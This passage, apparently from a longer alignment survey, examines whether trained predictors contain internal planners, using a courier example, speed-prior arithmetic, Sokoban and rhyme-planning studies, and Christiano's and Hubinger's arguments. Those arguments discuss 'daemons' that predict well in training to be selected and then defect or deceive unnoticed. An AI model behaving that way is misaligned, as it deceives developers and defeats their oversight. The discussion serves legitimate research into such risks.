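The failure would be easy to miss in a test that shows the predictor each correct move before asking for the next. Suppose there are five arms with four points each. A network that guesses the first point and looks up the other three would get the first right 20% of the time and the rest every time, for an average of 80%. It would predict the planner's individual steps fairly accurately, but it would be nearly useless for finding the way because it would choose the right arm no more often than chance.

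When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the network had to start at the goal, the same networks learned the task well. They also tried hiding the correct answers during training, which forced the network to work out every point from the diagram. This was usually too hard to learn, but on some easier diagrams the networks solved new examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this method doesn't work consistently, but cites its successes as further evidence that the usual training causes the failure.

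Brinkmann and colleagues also used ordinary next-item training, so this kind of training doesn't always prevent a network from learning to trace paths. Their trees probably made learning easier because the forks are at different distances from the goal. The network can start with forks just above the goal, where it only needs to trace one or two links, and then extend the method to forks farther away. In the diagrams with separate arms, the only fork is always at the end of the path farthest from the goal.

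A network may also need fewer layers if it can write down intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) mathematically constructs a single-layer transformer that finds paths in trees this way. The transformer outputs one node at a time, and each output becomes part of the input for the next pass. The planning is spread over many passes, so a researcher who examined only one would find a single step. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers could likewise carry out a search in its text even if its layers don't contain one.

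### Planning learned from rewards

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Two groups have studied networks that learned this game by reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for progress without training it on a planner's moves. Their results show what a planner looks like when a network has developed one in training, but not what a network learns from prediction alone.

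The networks all share a design with three layers, which run three times for each move and keep their activations from one move to the next. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the activations, for each square of the maze, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The predictions formed connected routes from the boxes to the marked squares. The network extended these routes from both ends at once. When a direct route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also change the network's behaviour by writing a different route into its activations.

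Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in another network of this design. Certain groups of activations each represent a direction, and a high value at a square means a box or the player will move that way from there. The network's weights extend a route one square at a time. At a wall, they produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can form. If two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

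To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these groups carried over from one move to the next. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other groups. They also made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The network also solves 4.7% more puzzles when it gets extra time to compute by seeing the opening position ten times before it has to move. An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that such a network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute, and that its training rewards this. The network's plan becomes longer and better during these first moves, and it predicts the network's actions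 about 50 steps ahead.

These networks come closer to the definition of an internal optimizer than the chess networks do. They form alternative routes, drop those that fail and find better ones when given more time. The strength of the activations works as a score, because it determines which of two conflicting routes survives. But it isn't clear that this score measures how well a route serves the goal of finishing the puzzle. Part of it reflects a bias toward straight routes, since the weights that extend a route straight are larger than those that turn it.

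A network of the same design might learn a similar method by predicting a planner's moves, because layers that run repeatedly can apply one step of a search many times. But training on rewards probably encourages such a method more strongly, because one bad push can make a reward-trained network fail the whole puzzle, while a network trained to predict moves would get only that one move wrong.

### Planning a rhyme

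Language models are first trained to predict text that people wrote, so they are closer to a general predictor of people than a chess network is. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked for planning in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the activations for that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

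This shows that the model had chosen a likely ending in advance and built the line to reach it. It also had more than one candidate available, but the experiment didn't show that it compared the lines they would lead to, or identify a score for choosing between them. The model may just have learned which words rhyme and which one fits a line about a carrot. The rest of the line has to lead to the chosen last word, so the model represents a goal and works towards it, but this alone doesn't make it an internal optimizer.

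## How a speed prior scores a planner against a heuristic

Many programs can fit the same record of a courier's journeys, including planners, rules of thumb and tables of stored answers. A learner choosing among them needs some preference besides accuracy. Theorists express this preference as a prior, which gives each program a probability before any data arrive. Step 4 of the argument relied on a prior that favours short programs. A speed prior also penalizes running time, so it may favour tables and rules of thumb over planners, which have to search. How strongly it does so depends on the formula for the penalty.

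### Three penalties

Let |p| be the length of a program in bits and t the number of steps it runs for. The simplest penalty counts description length alone:

cost = |p|, so the prior probability is proportional to 2^(−|p|)

Each extra bit halves the probability. Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*, raises the obvious objection that a short program is not much good if it takes the life of the universe to finish. Leonid Levin's alternative adds the logarithm of the running time:

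cost = |p| + log₂ t, so the prior probability is proportional to 2^(−|p|)/t

Doubling a program's running time raises Levin's penalty by as much as adding one bit to its length. This equivalence comes from a method of searching for programs. Suppose a computer works on all programs at once and gives each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of its time. A program that needs t steps will finish once the computer has taken t × 2^|p| steps in total. The base-2 logarithm of that total is |p| + log₂ t, which is Levin's penalty, so the penalty measures how long this search would take to find and run the program.

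Schmidhuber (2002) introduced the name in *The Speed Prior*. He postulated that the data no program can produce within t steps should have a total probability of at most about 1/t. *The New AI* describes his prior as a machine that writes a random program and runs it under a time allowance. For each new bit, the machine tosses a coin and halves the allowance. Whenever the allowance runs out, it tosses again to decide whether to double it or stop. Each bit of a program therefore requires two favorable tosses, one to produce the right bit and one to restore the halved allowance, so length counts twice. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that a program's weight in Schmidhuber's prior is 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor. They proposed a variant that uses Levin's penalty, which counts length only once.

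The third penalty grows in proportion to the computation:

cost = |p| + c × t

where c is the price of one step in bits. Fortnow describes a version by Eric Allender in which c is 1 and t is the time needed to produce any single bit of the output. A program that takes 400 steps pays 400 bits under this formula, compared with 8.6 under Levin's.

Circuit size works in a similar way. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, each of which performs one operation. A program can run the same line of code 400 times, but a circuit without loops needs separate gates for each repetition, so more computation means a larger circuit. Circuit size also penalizes description length, since the description has to specify every gate.

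### The courier's table against a planner

The program lengths, running times and accuracies in the courier calculations below are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Assume that a planner takes 500 bits to write down, and that the predictor receives the map and destination as input, so the program doesn't have to store them.

A table needs two bits per entry because there are four possible moves. For one map and one destination, it has 100 entries and takes 200 bits, which is fewer than the planner takes. Each further destination adds 200 bits.

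| Situations covered | Table | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| One map, one destination | 200 bits | 500 bits |
| One map, three destinations | 600 bits | 500 bits |
| One map, all 100 destinations | 20,000 bits | 500 bits |
| All destinations, any of 180 streets closed | about 3 × 10^58 bits | 500 bits |

A preference for short programs therefore doesn't always favour a planner. On a single map with a single destination, the planner is the shorter program only when the grid has more than 250 junctions. This threshold quantifies the requirement in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example that the maze be long and complicated.

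Levin's penalty hardly changes the comparison. The planner's 400 steps add 8.6 bits, for a total of 508.6. The planner would have to run for about 2^19,500 steps before it scored worse than the 20,000-bit table.

### A planner against a rule of thumb

The planner's more serious competitor is a short rule, such as heading for the destination and sidestepping any closed street. Assume the rule is 60 bits long, takes 5 steps per move, and predicts 90% of moves, while the planner is 500 bits long, takes 400 steps per move, and predicts 98%. Real programs would probably be longer, but only the difference in length affects the result.

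To weigh accuracy against length, we have to measure both in the same units. If a predictor gave probability p to the move the courier made, its error on that move is −log₂ p bits. Someone who had the predictor would need roughly that many more bits to reconstruct the move. We assume each predictor gives its favoured move a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other three moves.

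| | Planner | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 500 bits | 60 bits |
| Steps per move | 400 | 5 |
| Moves predicted correctly | 98% | 90% |
| Error when correct | 0.029 bits | 0.152 bits |
| Error when wrong | 7.229 bits | 4.907 bits |
| Average error per move | 0.173 bits | 0.627 bits |

The averages weight the two kinds of error by how often they occur. For the planner, this is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 7.229 = 0.173. The planner therefore saves about 0.454 bits per move. It starts with a disadvantage of 440 bits because of its length, and on description length alone it makes this up after

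440 / 0.454 ≈ 968 moves

(using the unrounded saving of 0.45435 bits, as in the results that follow). With Levin's penalty, the planner also has to pay for taking 80 times as many steps, and log₂ 80 is about 6.3 bits. It overtakes the rule after

(440 + 6.3) / 0.454 ≈ 982 moves

So with the logarithmic penalty, the planner needs only 14 more moves to become as probable as the rule. Ten moves after that, it is about 23 times as probable. The penalty doesn't grow as the record gets longer, because the planner takes 80 times as many steps as the rule however many moves there are.

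Counting program length twice, as Schmidhuber's prior does, makes less difference than it seems to. In the formal definition, the program has to output the courier's moves exactly, so it must include corrections for the predictor's errors. The prior counts these corrections twice too, and the planner overtakes the heuristic after about 975 moves. If a designer counted the predictor's length twice but the corrections only once, the planner would overtake it after about 1,951 moves.

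The accuracies matter much more. If the planner predicted only 92% of moves, it would save less than 0.1 bits per move and need about 4,500 moves to catch up, with or without Levin's penalty. If the couriers followed the rule, the planner would be no more accurate than the rule and would never catch up under any of these penalties.

### What a logarithmic penalty guarantees

Filan and colleagues proved a general result that helps to explain why Levin's penalty can't keep a better planner out for long. Suppose a process generates a sequence at random, and a program can estimate the probabilities in polynomial time, up to a constant factor. Let L be the total loss, such as the expected number of errors, of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Over n steps, the extra loss of a predictor based on their prior is at most

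2D + 2√(LD), where D grows no faster than log n

The average extra loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as the record grows. If the sequence has no randomness, the predictor makes at most on the order of log n errors in total. So if a courier's choices come from an efficient planning procedure with some noise, this prior will eventually predict them about as well as possible, even if the best rule of thumb runs much faster. For Schmidhuber's own prior, Filan and colleagues could prove such a bound only for sequences without randomness, because the prior in effect squares the probability of random data.

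They also showed that a slow program eventually contributes nothing to the prediction if a faster program prints the same sequence and the ratio of the slow program's running time to the faster one's grows without limit. This result doesn't exclude the planner, because its running time stays at 80 times the rule's and because the two programs make different predictions.

No practical learner can use these priors exactly. Filan and colleagues' best methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for their variant, and they proved that no polynomial-time method exists for either. They assume that a polynomial-time predictor could approximate the prior well, then use it to build a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. A program could generate this sequence in polynomial time, so the predictor should make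 few errors on it. This contradicts the way the sequence was built, which makes the predictor wrong at every step.

### When every step costs the same

A linear penalty can exclude the planner permanently, but only if the designer applies it to every prediction. Allender's formula counts the time per output bit only once, so the planner's 395 extra steps add 395 bits to its penalty. The planner then overtakes the rule after (440 + 395) / 0.454 ≈ 1,838 moves. Circuit size works more like Allender's formula, since a designer who uses one circuit for every move counts its gates only once.

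Now suppose the designer charges c bits for every step on every move. The planner's extra steps cost 395c per move, while its better predictions save 0.454 bits. The two are equal when

c = 0.454 / 395 ≈ 0.00115 bits per step

or about one bit for every 870 steps. Above this price, the planner falls further behind with every move, and no amount of data can help it.

| Price per step | Planner overtakes the rule after |
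|---|---|
| 0 | 968 moves |
| 0.0005 bits | about 1,700 moves |
| 0.001 bits | about 7,400 moves |
| More than 0.00115 bits | never |

The threshold also depends on whether the planner can save its work. Reusing one breadth-first search for all ten moves of a journey takes about 40 steps per move instead of 400, which raises the threshold to about 0.013 bits. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a trained model that can store intermediate results incurs a smaller time penalty for each answer, which makes mesa-optimizers more likely.

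The theory does not determine how heavily to penalize each computation step. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, counts this as a weakness of speed priors that combine running time with program length, because the designer has to find the right balance between them. Using circuit size instead fixes the balance in advance, but there is no particular reason to expect that balance to be right.

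A heavy penalty on computation can also select a program that fails in new conditions. Hubinger's example is a simulation of balls bouncing in a box. If most collisions in the training data are between neighbouring balls, a speed prior favours a program that checks only for those. This program runs faster than one that checks every pair, but it fails once the balls mix. Similarly, a courier rule that ignores distant closures could do well in training and badly in a week when half the city's streets are closed. More varied training data would help, as Hubinger says, because the faster program would then make serious mistakes during training.

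Hubinger also writes that a strong enough speed penalty produces a lookup table. Commenters on his post pointed out that this depends on what counts as a step. A circuit needs about log₂ n successive choices to find one row among n, or about 193 for the courier's full table. A rule that looks at only a few nearby streets can be faster. One commenter suggested measuring speed in a physical model where signals take time to travel along wires. If each row filled one cubic cell, the full table would be a cube about 2.5 × 10^19 cells wide, and fetching a distant row would take far longer than planning the route.

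### Searching in training or at run time

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that penalizing description length favours mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time disfavours them. Their maze example illustrates the effect of a length penalty. A time penalty instead favours working out useful rules during training, so that the trained model has less to compute when it runs.

They also give a simple formula for how a training process should divide the work. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one route out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Let P be the total optimization that training can apply, x the optimization that the trained model performs for itself in each situation, and f(x) the amount of P that it takes to produce such a model. Training spends the remainder, P − f(x), on tuning the model's behaviour for N different situations.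 The best choice of x is

x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x]

which means the x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. Training has to spread its tuning over all N situations, while the model can apply its own search entirely to the situation it is in.

For an example with invented numbers, let P be 10,000 bits and f(x) be x². With N = 20 situations, the best choice is 10 bits of search at run time, which raises the total for each situation only from 500 bits to 505. With N = 200, the best choice is 100 bits. Producing the search procedure then uses all of P, and the total per situation is 100 bits, compared with 50 if the model doesn't search. In general, another bit of search is worth adding as long as producing it uses fewer than N bits from training.

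Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most questionable assumption, at least for the courier, is that every situation needs a completely different policy. There are 2^180 patterns of closures, but training can tune one rule for sidestepping closed streets that works for a vast number of them. The effective N may therefore be much smaller than the number of maps.

The formula also has no penalty for running time. One way to add this penalty is to subtract kx, where k is the penalty for each bit of search at run time. Another bit of search is then worth adding only if training uses fewer than N(1 − k) bits to produce it. If k is between 0 and 1, search is still worth adding when conditions are varied enough, but if k is 1 or more, it never is. This matches the courier calculation, where a linear penalty on every move either delays the planner or excludes it permanently.

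The hypothesis therefore gives the right direction for the courier, with exceptions. A length penalty favours the table over the planner when the task is small enough, and a logarithmic time penalty disfavours the planner so slightly that data from 14 more moves cancels it out.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation whether it has learned a rule or a search, so ordinary training doesn't penalize extra steps until the search no longer fits in the network. Hubinger and colleagues also note that gradual training may never reach a search procedure that only works once most of it is in place. One commenter on Hubinger's post thinks that priors over programs are a poor guide to networks in general, and that the chance of a network's random starting weights containing a given mechanism matters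 more.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Evidence from Leela's policy network only partly supports this.

### Whether search can tie with a stored answer

In *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, Demski argues that a logarithmic penalty might be enough to stop mesa-optimizers (which he calls by an older name, "optimization daemons") from having an advantage. He starts from the pessimistic assumption that the only ways to be intelligent are to search through all the possibilities or to have built-in knowledge that narrows the search. He also assumes that each bit of this knowledge can at best halve the search.

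Suppose the answer to a problem is a route of ten moves, which takes 20 bits to write down. A program that stores the route gets a 20-bit penalty for length. A program that tries all 2^20 routes, about a million, gets a penalty of log₂ 2^20 = 20 bits for running time. A program that stores the first 8 bits and searches for the other 12 gets a penalty of 8 + 12 = 20 bits. The penalties are equal, or search has a slightly larger one because it also needs code to generate and check routes. So for any answer a mesa-optimizer would find, a program that just contains the answer is at least as probable.

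Demski calls the argument "very fake" and offers it as a possible starting point for real mathematics. One limitation is that the tie holds only for a single question. Suppose the predictor has to answer 100 unrelated questions of this kind. Storing the answers takes 2,000 bits. Searching for all of them takes 100 × 2^20 steps, which has a base-2 logarithm of only 26.6. Even with 500 bits of code, the search totals about 527 bits, far less than storing the answers. This case is more relevant to predicting people, which requires answering many questions.

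A reply to Demski's post attacks the assumption directly with a system of linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 counts as 0. For example:

x + y = 1, y + z = 1, x + y + z = 0

Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts for n unknowns. But adding the first equation to the third cancels x and y and leaves z = 1. The second equation then gives y = 0, and the first gives x = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, takes roughly n³ steps, and its code is the same length for any number of unknowns.

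With 1,000 unknowns, storing the solution and trying every combination each score 1,000 bits. If the code for Gaussian elimination takes 500 bits, that method scores about 500 + log₂ 1,000³ ≈ 530 bits, which is better than either. The code contains far less information than the answer but still avoids almost all of the search, a combination that Demski's assumption rules out.

According to the reply, the assumption is more plausible for NP-hard problems but is probably a bad model of intelligence in general. If all intelligence were like that, any intelligent system would need an enormous description, and there would be no better way to build one than brute force.

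Demski suggested that people can use a smarter search because evolution put a great deal of advice into their genes. Another commenter tried to check this by counting bits. The human genome holds about 4 billion bits, and the running time of all of humanity, at a generous 10^36 steps, adds only about 120 more under the logarithmic penalty. The commenter estimated that people have produced far more meaningful text than that total would allow. Someone else answered that the advice could be a short learning algorithm, which would yield a lot of apparent optimization from few bits. If so, it would be another short program that outperforms both brute force and stored answers.

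Gaussian elimination never compares candidate solutions, so a predictor that used it wouldn't contain an internal optimizer. Breadth-first search also beats both of Demski's alternatives, but it finds the courier's route by searching. On an open grid, it needs about 400 street checks for the longest journey, while trying every sequence of 18 moves would take about 69 billion attempts. A logarithmic penalty favours short, efficient programs whether or not they search. Demski concludes that if some forms of intelligence aren't just search, the worst case may be worse than the one he started from, because a speed prior could then favour an intelligent agent over the stored answer.

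## Whether the fastest accurate predictor can still contain search

The planner and the rule of thumb are only two of the programs that could predict the courier. To avoid unnecessary machinery, a designer could pick the smallest of all possible circuits that predict accurately enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in *Open question* (2018) whether even this circuit could be an agent with aims of its own, which he called a daemon. One of his examples was the smallest circuit that predicts his own behaviour.

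### Why a smaller circuit might leave the agent out

Developers who pick whichever algorithm has predicted best so far might pick an agent that predicts well only because it has realized that developers keep good predictors. Once conditions change, it could give them false predictions that serve its own aims. Christiano was fairly convinced that this is a real problem for an idealized learner that judges programs by length alone and lets them run for as long as they need. He suspected that it would not be a problem for a learner that selected only for computational efficiency.

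He reasoned that such an agent has to work out whether it should predict well, and in training the answer is always yes. A circuit that starts from this answer makes the same predictions with fewer gates, and it has no step at which it could decide to predict badly. He also made the point by saying that the gates that do the work of producing each prediction form a smaller circuit inside the agent.

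Christiano had no proof. One obstacle is that the agent's reasoning about whether to predict well could be intertwined with the prediction itself, in the extreme case by cryptographic scrambling. No efficient procedure could then turn the agent's circuit into the smaller one. A commenter replied that the argument requires only that the smaller circuit exist, however hard it is to find.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, argued that evolution selects people for leaving descendants, but people couldn't work out how to behave from that goal alone, so they evolved simpler goals that used to lead to descendants, such as eating tasty food and making friends. The smallest circuit that left as many descendants might well pursue those simpler goals too, and would keep pursuing them where they no longer helped.

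Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. A downstream daemon does the task well as a means to something that results from it, such as surviving the selection. An upstream daemon wants something that leads to doing the task well, at least in training, as a taste for food once led to descendants. He thought his argument could apply only to downstream daemons. He had usually considered upstream ones much more likely but easier to deal with, because developers can test them in a broad range of situations. A downstream daemon would look for the first chance to defect unnoticed by the developers.

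The courier's planner resembles an upstream daemon, although it doesn't plan for anything outside its calculation. It searches for the shortest route, which gives good predictions as long as couriers take that route. If couriers began to avoid a dangerous street, the planner would still find the shortest routes, but its predictions would get worse. The planner contains no reasoning about whether to predict well, so a smaller circuit can't save gates by leaving such reasoning out. Therefore, even if Christiano's argument is entirely correct, the predictor could still contain an internal optimizer.

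Counting gates also shows that a search can be a small circuit. Breadth-first search can run in rounds, where each round marks every junction that an open street connects to a junction already marked. The grid has 360 one-way links between neighbouring junctions, and each link takes two gates per round. No shortest route is longer than 99 moves, so 99 rounds are enough, and they take about 71,000 gates. Including the gates that read off the best move, the circuit needs fewer than 200,000. The full table has about 1.5 × 10^58 rows, and a circuit that stores it needs gates for every row, even if each prediction depends on only one. So the smallest circuit that predicts an optimal courier on every map cannot be the table. It may not be a search either, since a smaller circuit might use some other method.

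### When the task already contains an agent

The objection closest to goal-based prediction came from a commenter who imagined training a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The commenter argued that if the circuit predicts the opponent well, it already contains an adversarial agent. The commenter then changed the example to address the possible reply that the developers asked for an adversary and got one. In the new version, the later games differ from the training games, and the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent plays a strategy chosen so that the best response to it is as easy as possible to beat. The developers win the training games, then lose the later ones.

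In a rock-paper-scissors version of the trap, the opponent plays rock throughout training, the developers learn to play paper, and the opponent then switches to scissors. A circuit that always predicts rock is accurate throughout training, yet it contains no agent. The trap works because the opponent changes strategy, whether or not the circuit contains a copy of the opponent. The commenter's claim about the circuit holds only if the game is complicated enough that accurate prediction requires the opponent's own reasoning.

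Another comment described a circuit that takes any program as input and outputs the first steps of running it. If someone gave it a program that simulates a person, the circuit would simulate that person, even if it were the smallest circuit for its task.

Another commenter considered an agent whose behaviour contains random mistakes. The simplest good predictor wouldn't memorize the mistakes, so its output would serve the agent's goal better than the agent's own behaviour. With β at 1, the courier in the earlier example goes the wrong way 12% of the time, but the move the predictor rates most probable is always a right one. Anyone who followed those predictions would usually arrive before the courier. This advantage comes from leaving out the noise, and both a table and a planner would have it.

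Christiano answered that a theorem would probably have to assume a "generic" problem, ruling out problems "with the consequentialism embedded in them". Consequentialism here means choosing actions for their outcomes. He wanted to know whether selecting for small circuits can produce an agent that the task doesn't call for. Finding an agent in the circuit doesn't answer his question if the task is to reproduce an agent's behaviour.

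Predicting people can't meet this condition, because people choose many of their actions for the outcomes they expect. Christiano's example, a circuit that predicts his behaviour, doesn't meet it. So a proof that the smallest circuits for generic problems contain no daemons would not cover the forecasts of human behaviour that a Scientist AI would have to make.

Whether the fastest predictor contains search also depends on the required accuracy, which Christiano leaves open by asking about prediction "at some level of accuracy". The best chess policies predict over half of people's moves without an explicit search, and some of those moves come from players who did look ahead. At that accuracy, the smallest circuit might leave out most of the players' reasoning. Leaving it out would be much harder if the circuit had to predict moves almost perfectly in unfamiliar positions.

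### Hubinger's construction

Evan Hubinger took up Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He was mainly concerned with models that perform well in training to get selected and then behave differently. Such a model has to spend time checking whether training is over, so penalizing running time looked promising. Hubinger argued that the penalty can still fail, because the smallest circuit may have to do some training of its own.

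His argument has five steps:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with a good enough average score searches for a policy and then runs it. One task might be to classify an image, given some labelled examples.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task, which starts by drawing one of them at random and then continues as that task.
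4. If there are N tasks and V_i(π) is the expected score of circuit π on task i, its expected score on the large task is (1/N) Σ V_i(π). This is just its average score on the separate tasks. The same circuits are therefore good enough, and the smallest one is also the same.
5. The random draw sometimes selects the task from step 2, so the smallest circuit for the large task sometimes behaves deceptively.

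The fastest way to search for a policy doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. Suppose a predictor, implemented as a circuit, receives 20 past moves by an unfamiliar courier, tries short programs on them and uses the first one that fits. It would accept a slow planner as readily as a quick rule, provided the circuit had enough gates to run either. The designer prefers a small circuit for the whole predictor, but the predictor doesn't apply that preference to the programs it tries. Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

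A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property of a policy's behaviour, such as turning west at a particular junction. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. It only shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with that property. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general. He said he included search to make it plausible that such a set of tasks exists, and that he would be less confident of the assumptions in other cases.

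The mathematics is therefore sound, but the conclusion depends on the premise in the first two steps. Another commenter doubted that searching for a policy would ever be the fastest solution. Programmers use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good image classifier directly, but a directly written one would run faster than a program that first had to learn. A circuit for several tasks could identify the task and then apply the best policy for it.

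Hubinger replied that storing policies takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, while the learning algorithm stays the same size. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, which is shaped like a bowl. He would be surprised if any method were much faster than something like gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill. The commenter accepted that the learning algorithm would outperform a table, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to outperform the algorithm.

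Part of Hubinger's premise is hard to avoid when the task is to predict people. A general predictor will have to predict people it has no record of, so it has to learn something about them at run time from the few actions it sees. Inverse planning does this by testing possible goals, but ToMnet did it without explicitly testing candidates. Whether search is the most efficient way to do this remains open.

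Christiano later called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. He then asked whether the search for small circuits causes the deception or is only "an innocent bystander". If it doesn't cause the deception, developers might be able to encourage the circuit to take the same precautions in its own searches. Suppose the circuit forecasts something too far in the future for people to check, so they have to judge the method behind the forecast. If they understand why a search that penalizes computation is safer, they will put more trust in forecasts that come from one. Training on their judgments would then push the circuit towards safer searches. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether this could work, but plausible enough that Hubinger's example shouldn't put people off speed penalties.

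### What else the computation could do

Hubinger noted that his example doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that search is usually a poor use of a real network's computation. Human programmers tend to look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, which is often a search with a simple objective. Training instead selects the best approximate solution that fits a fixed budget. The post's example is a budget of 50 sequential steps, with up to 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search uses up part of this budget that a better policy could have used.

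In the courier calculation, the planner took 395 more steps per move than the rule of thumb and improved the predictions by 0.454 bits per move. If another set of rules could use those 395 steps to improve them by 0.6 bits, training should favour the rules, even though the planner is much shorter to write down. If no rules could improve them by more than 0.3 bits, the planner would be the better use of those steps. Whether a network should search therefore depends on how much regularity rules could still capture.

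The post therefore makes an exception for randomized mazes and other settings with few regularities, where shortcuts don't work well and a search displaces little of value. The networks that learned Sokoban fit this exception. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues even present theirs as a model organism, meaning a simple example that researchers can use to study mesa-optimizers. The post also limits its claim to programs that compare candidates. A network could still have a goal and steer towards it without comparing candidates, as a thermostat does by measuring the difference between the actual and desired temperature.

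A commenter objected that a network could fall between pure search and no search, by learning many heuristics about what usually works and using them to search far more efficiently. The respondent accepted that search is a matter of degree, and suggested that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a bad action.

The A* algorithm shows this on the courier's grid. It always extends the route with the lowest total of moves so far and estimated moves remaining. If the estimate is always zero, A* spreads out like breadth-first search and may examine all 100 junctions. If every street is open and the estimate is the exact distance, it can reach the farthest corner by extending its route from only 18 junctions. At each one, it compares at most four neighbours, just as the simplest rule of thumb does. Closures make the estimate less reliable, so A* searches more junctions. A network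 could similarly rely on heuristics in familiar surroundings and search further ahead only where they fail.

Other commenters wanted a broader definition, under which search is any general method that takes an objective and returns a plan that scores well on it. People solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and may consider only a few dozen complete solutions. They are still searching under the broader definition, while *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* would call this "not very search-like". The two sides also disagreed about networks trained to imitate a game engine's search, and the later experiments on Leela support neither side fully. The narrower definition is the relevant one for the claim that a predictor contains an internal optimizer, because it requires candidates and scores. But a predictor could be generally able to pursue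 whatever goal someone gives it without meeting that definition.

### Which penalty real training resembles

A speed prior penalizes each step or each doubling of the running time. Ordinary neural network training is more like setting a fixed limit on computation, because a forward pass (one run through the layers) always takes the same amount.

Training may also favour simple solutions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who gave simple networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. Functions with short descriptions came up more often, even before any training. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that small networks can encode small circuits, but leaves open whether the preference extends to all short programs. A planner has a short description but may run for a long time, so a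 preference for short descriptions can't lead training to a planner if the network has too few layers to run one.

According to the 2022 post, training favours a small weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights, rather than a short description. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) equates the smallest possible norm with the length of the shortest program, which would reconcile the two ideas. But we could infer little about ordinary networks from this unless training found weights close to that minimum.

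The limit on sequential steps is better established. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that transformers, the networks behind language models, do a vast amount of computation in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence. A network with few layers should therefore struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. Widening the network is a poor substitute for adding layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a network with a fixed number of layers can solve certain harder problems only if its width grows drastically with the length of the input. For some of these problems, adding layers slowly as the input grows is enough.

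The courier's grid shows how a network with few layers can find long routes. Once one round of computation has found all the shortest routes up to some length, the next can join them in pairs to find routes up to twice as long. Starting from single streets, seven rounds cover routes of up to 128 moves, more than the 99 that the grid can require. Each round tests 100 possible meeting points for each of 10,000 pairs of junctions, or about 7 million combinations in total. Breadth-first search needs only about 400 street checks, but it can take up to 99 rounds. A speed prior that counts every operation gives much more weight to breadth-first search, while a wide network with few layers could fit only the method that joins routes.

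Some of the theoretical limits are too loose to rule out planning in actual models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu about tasks that apply L functions one after another. A transformer with L layers must fail at these tasks if H × d × p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number and n the size of the problem. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, H × d × p is 65,536, so even for a single layer the theorem applies only if n is at least 2^256, or about 10^77. The paper accordingly uses the theorem only as conceptual motivation.

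Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. On questions that take people about three minutes, the best models succeeded 50% of the time. The length of question that models can answer at this success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. This suggests that models can do increasing amounts of reasoning without writing it out, but it doesn't measure search, because a model may instantly recall what a person needs three minutes to work out.

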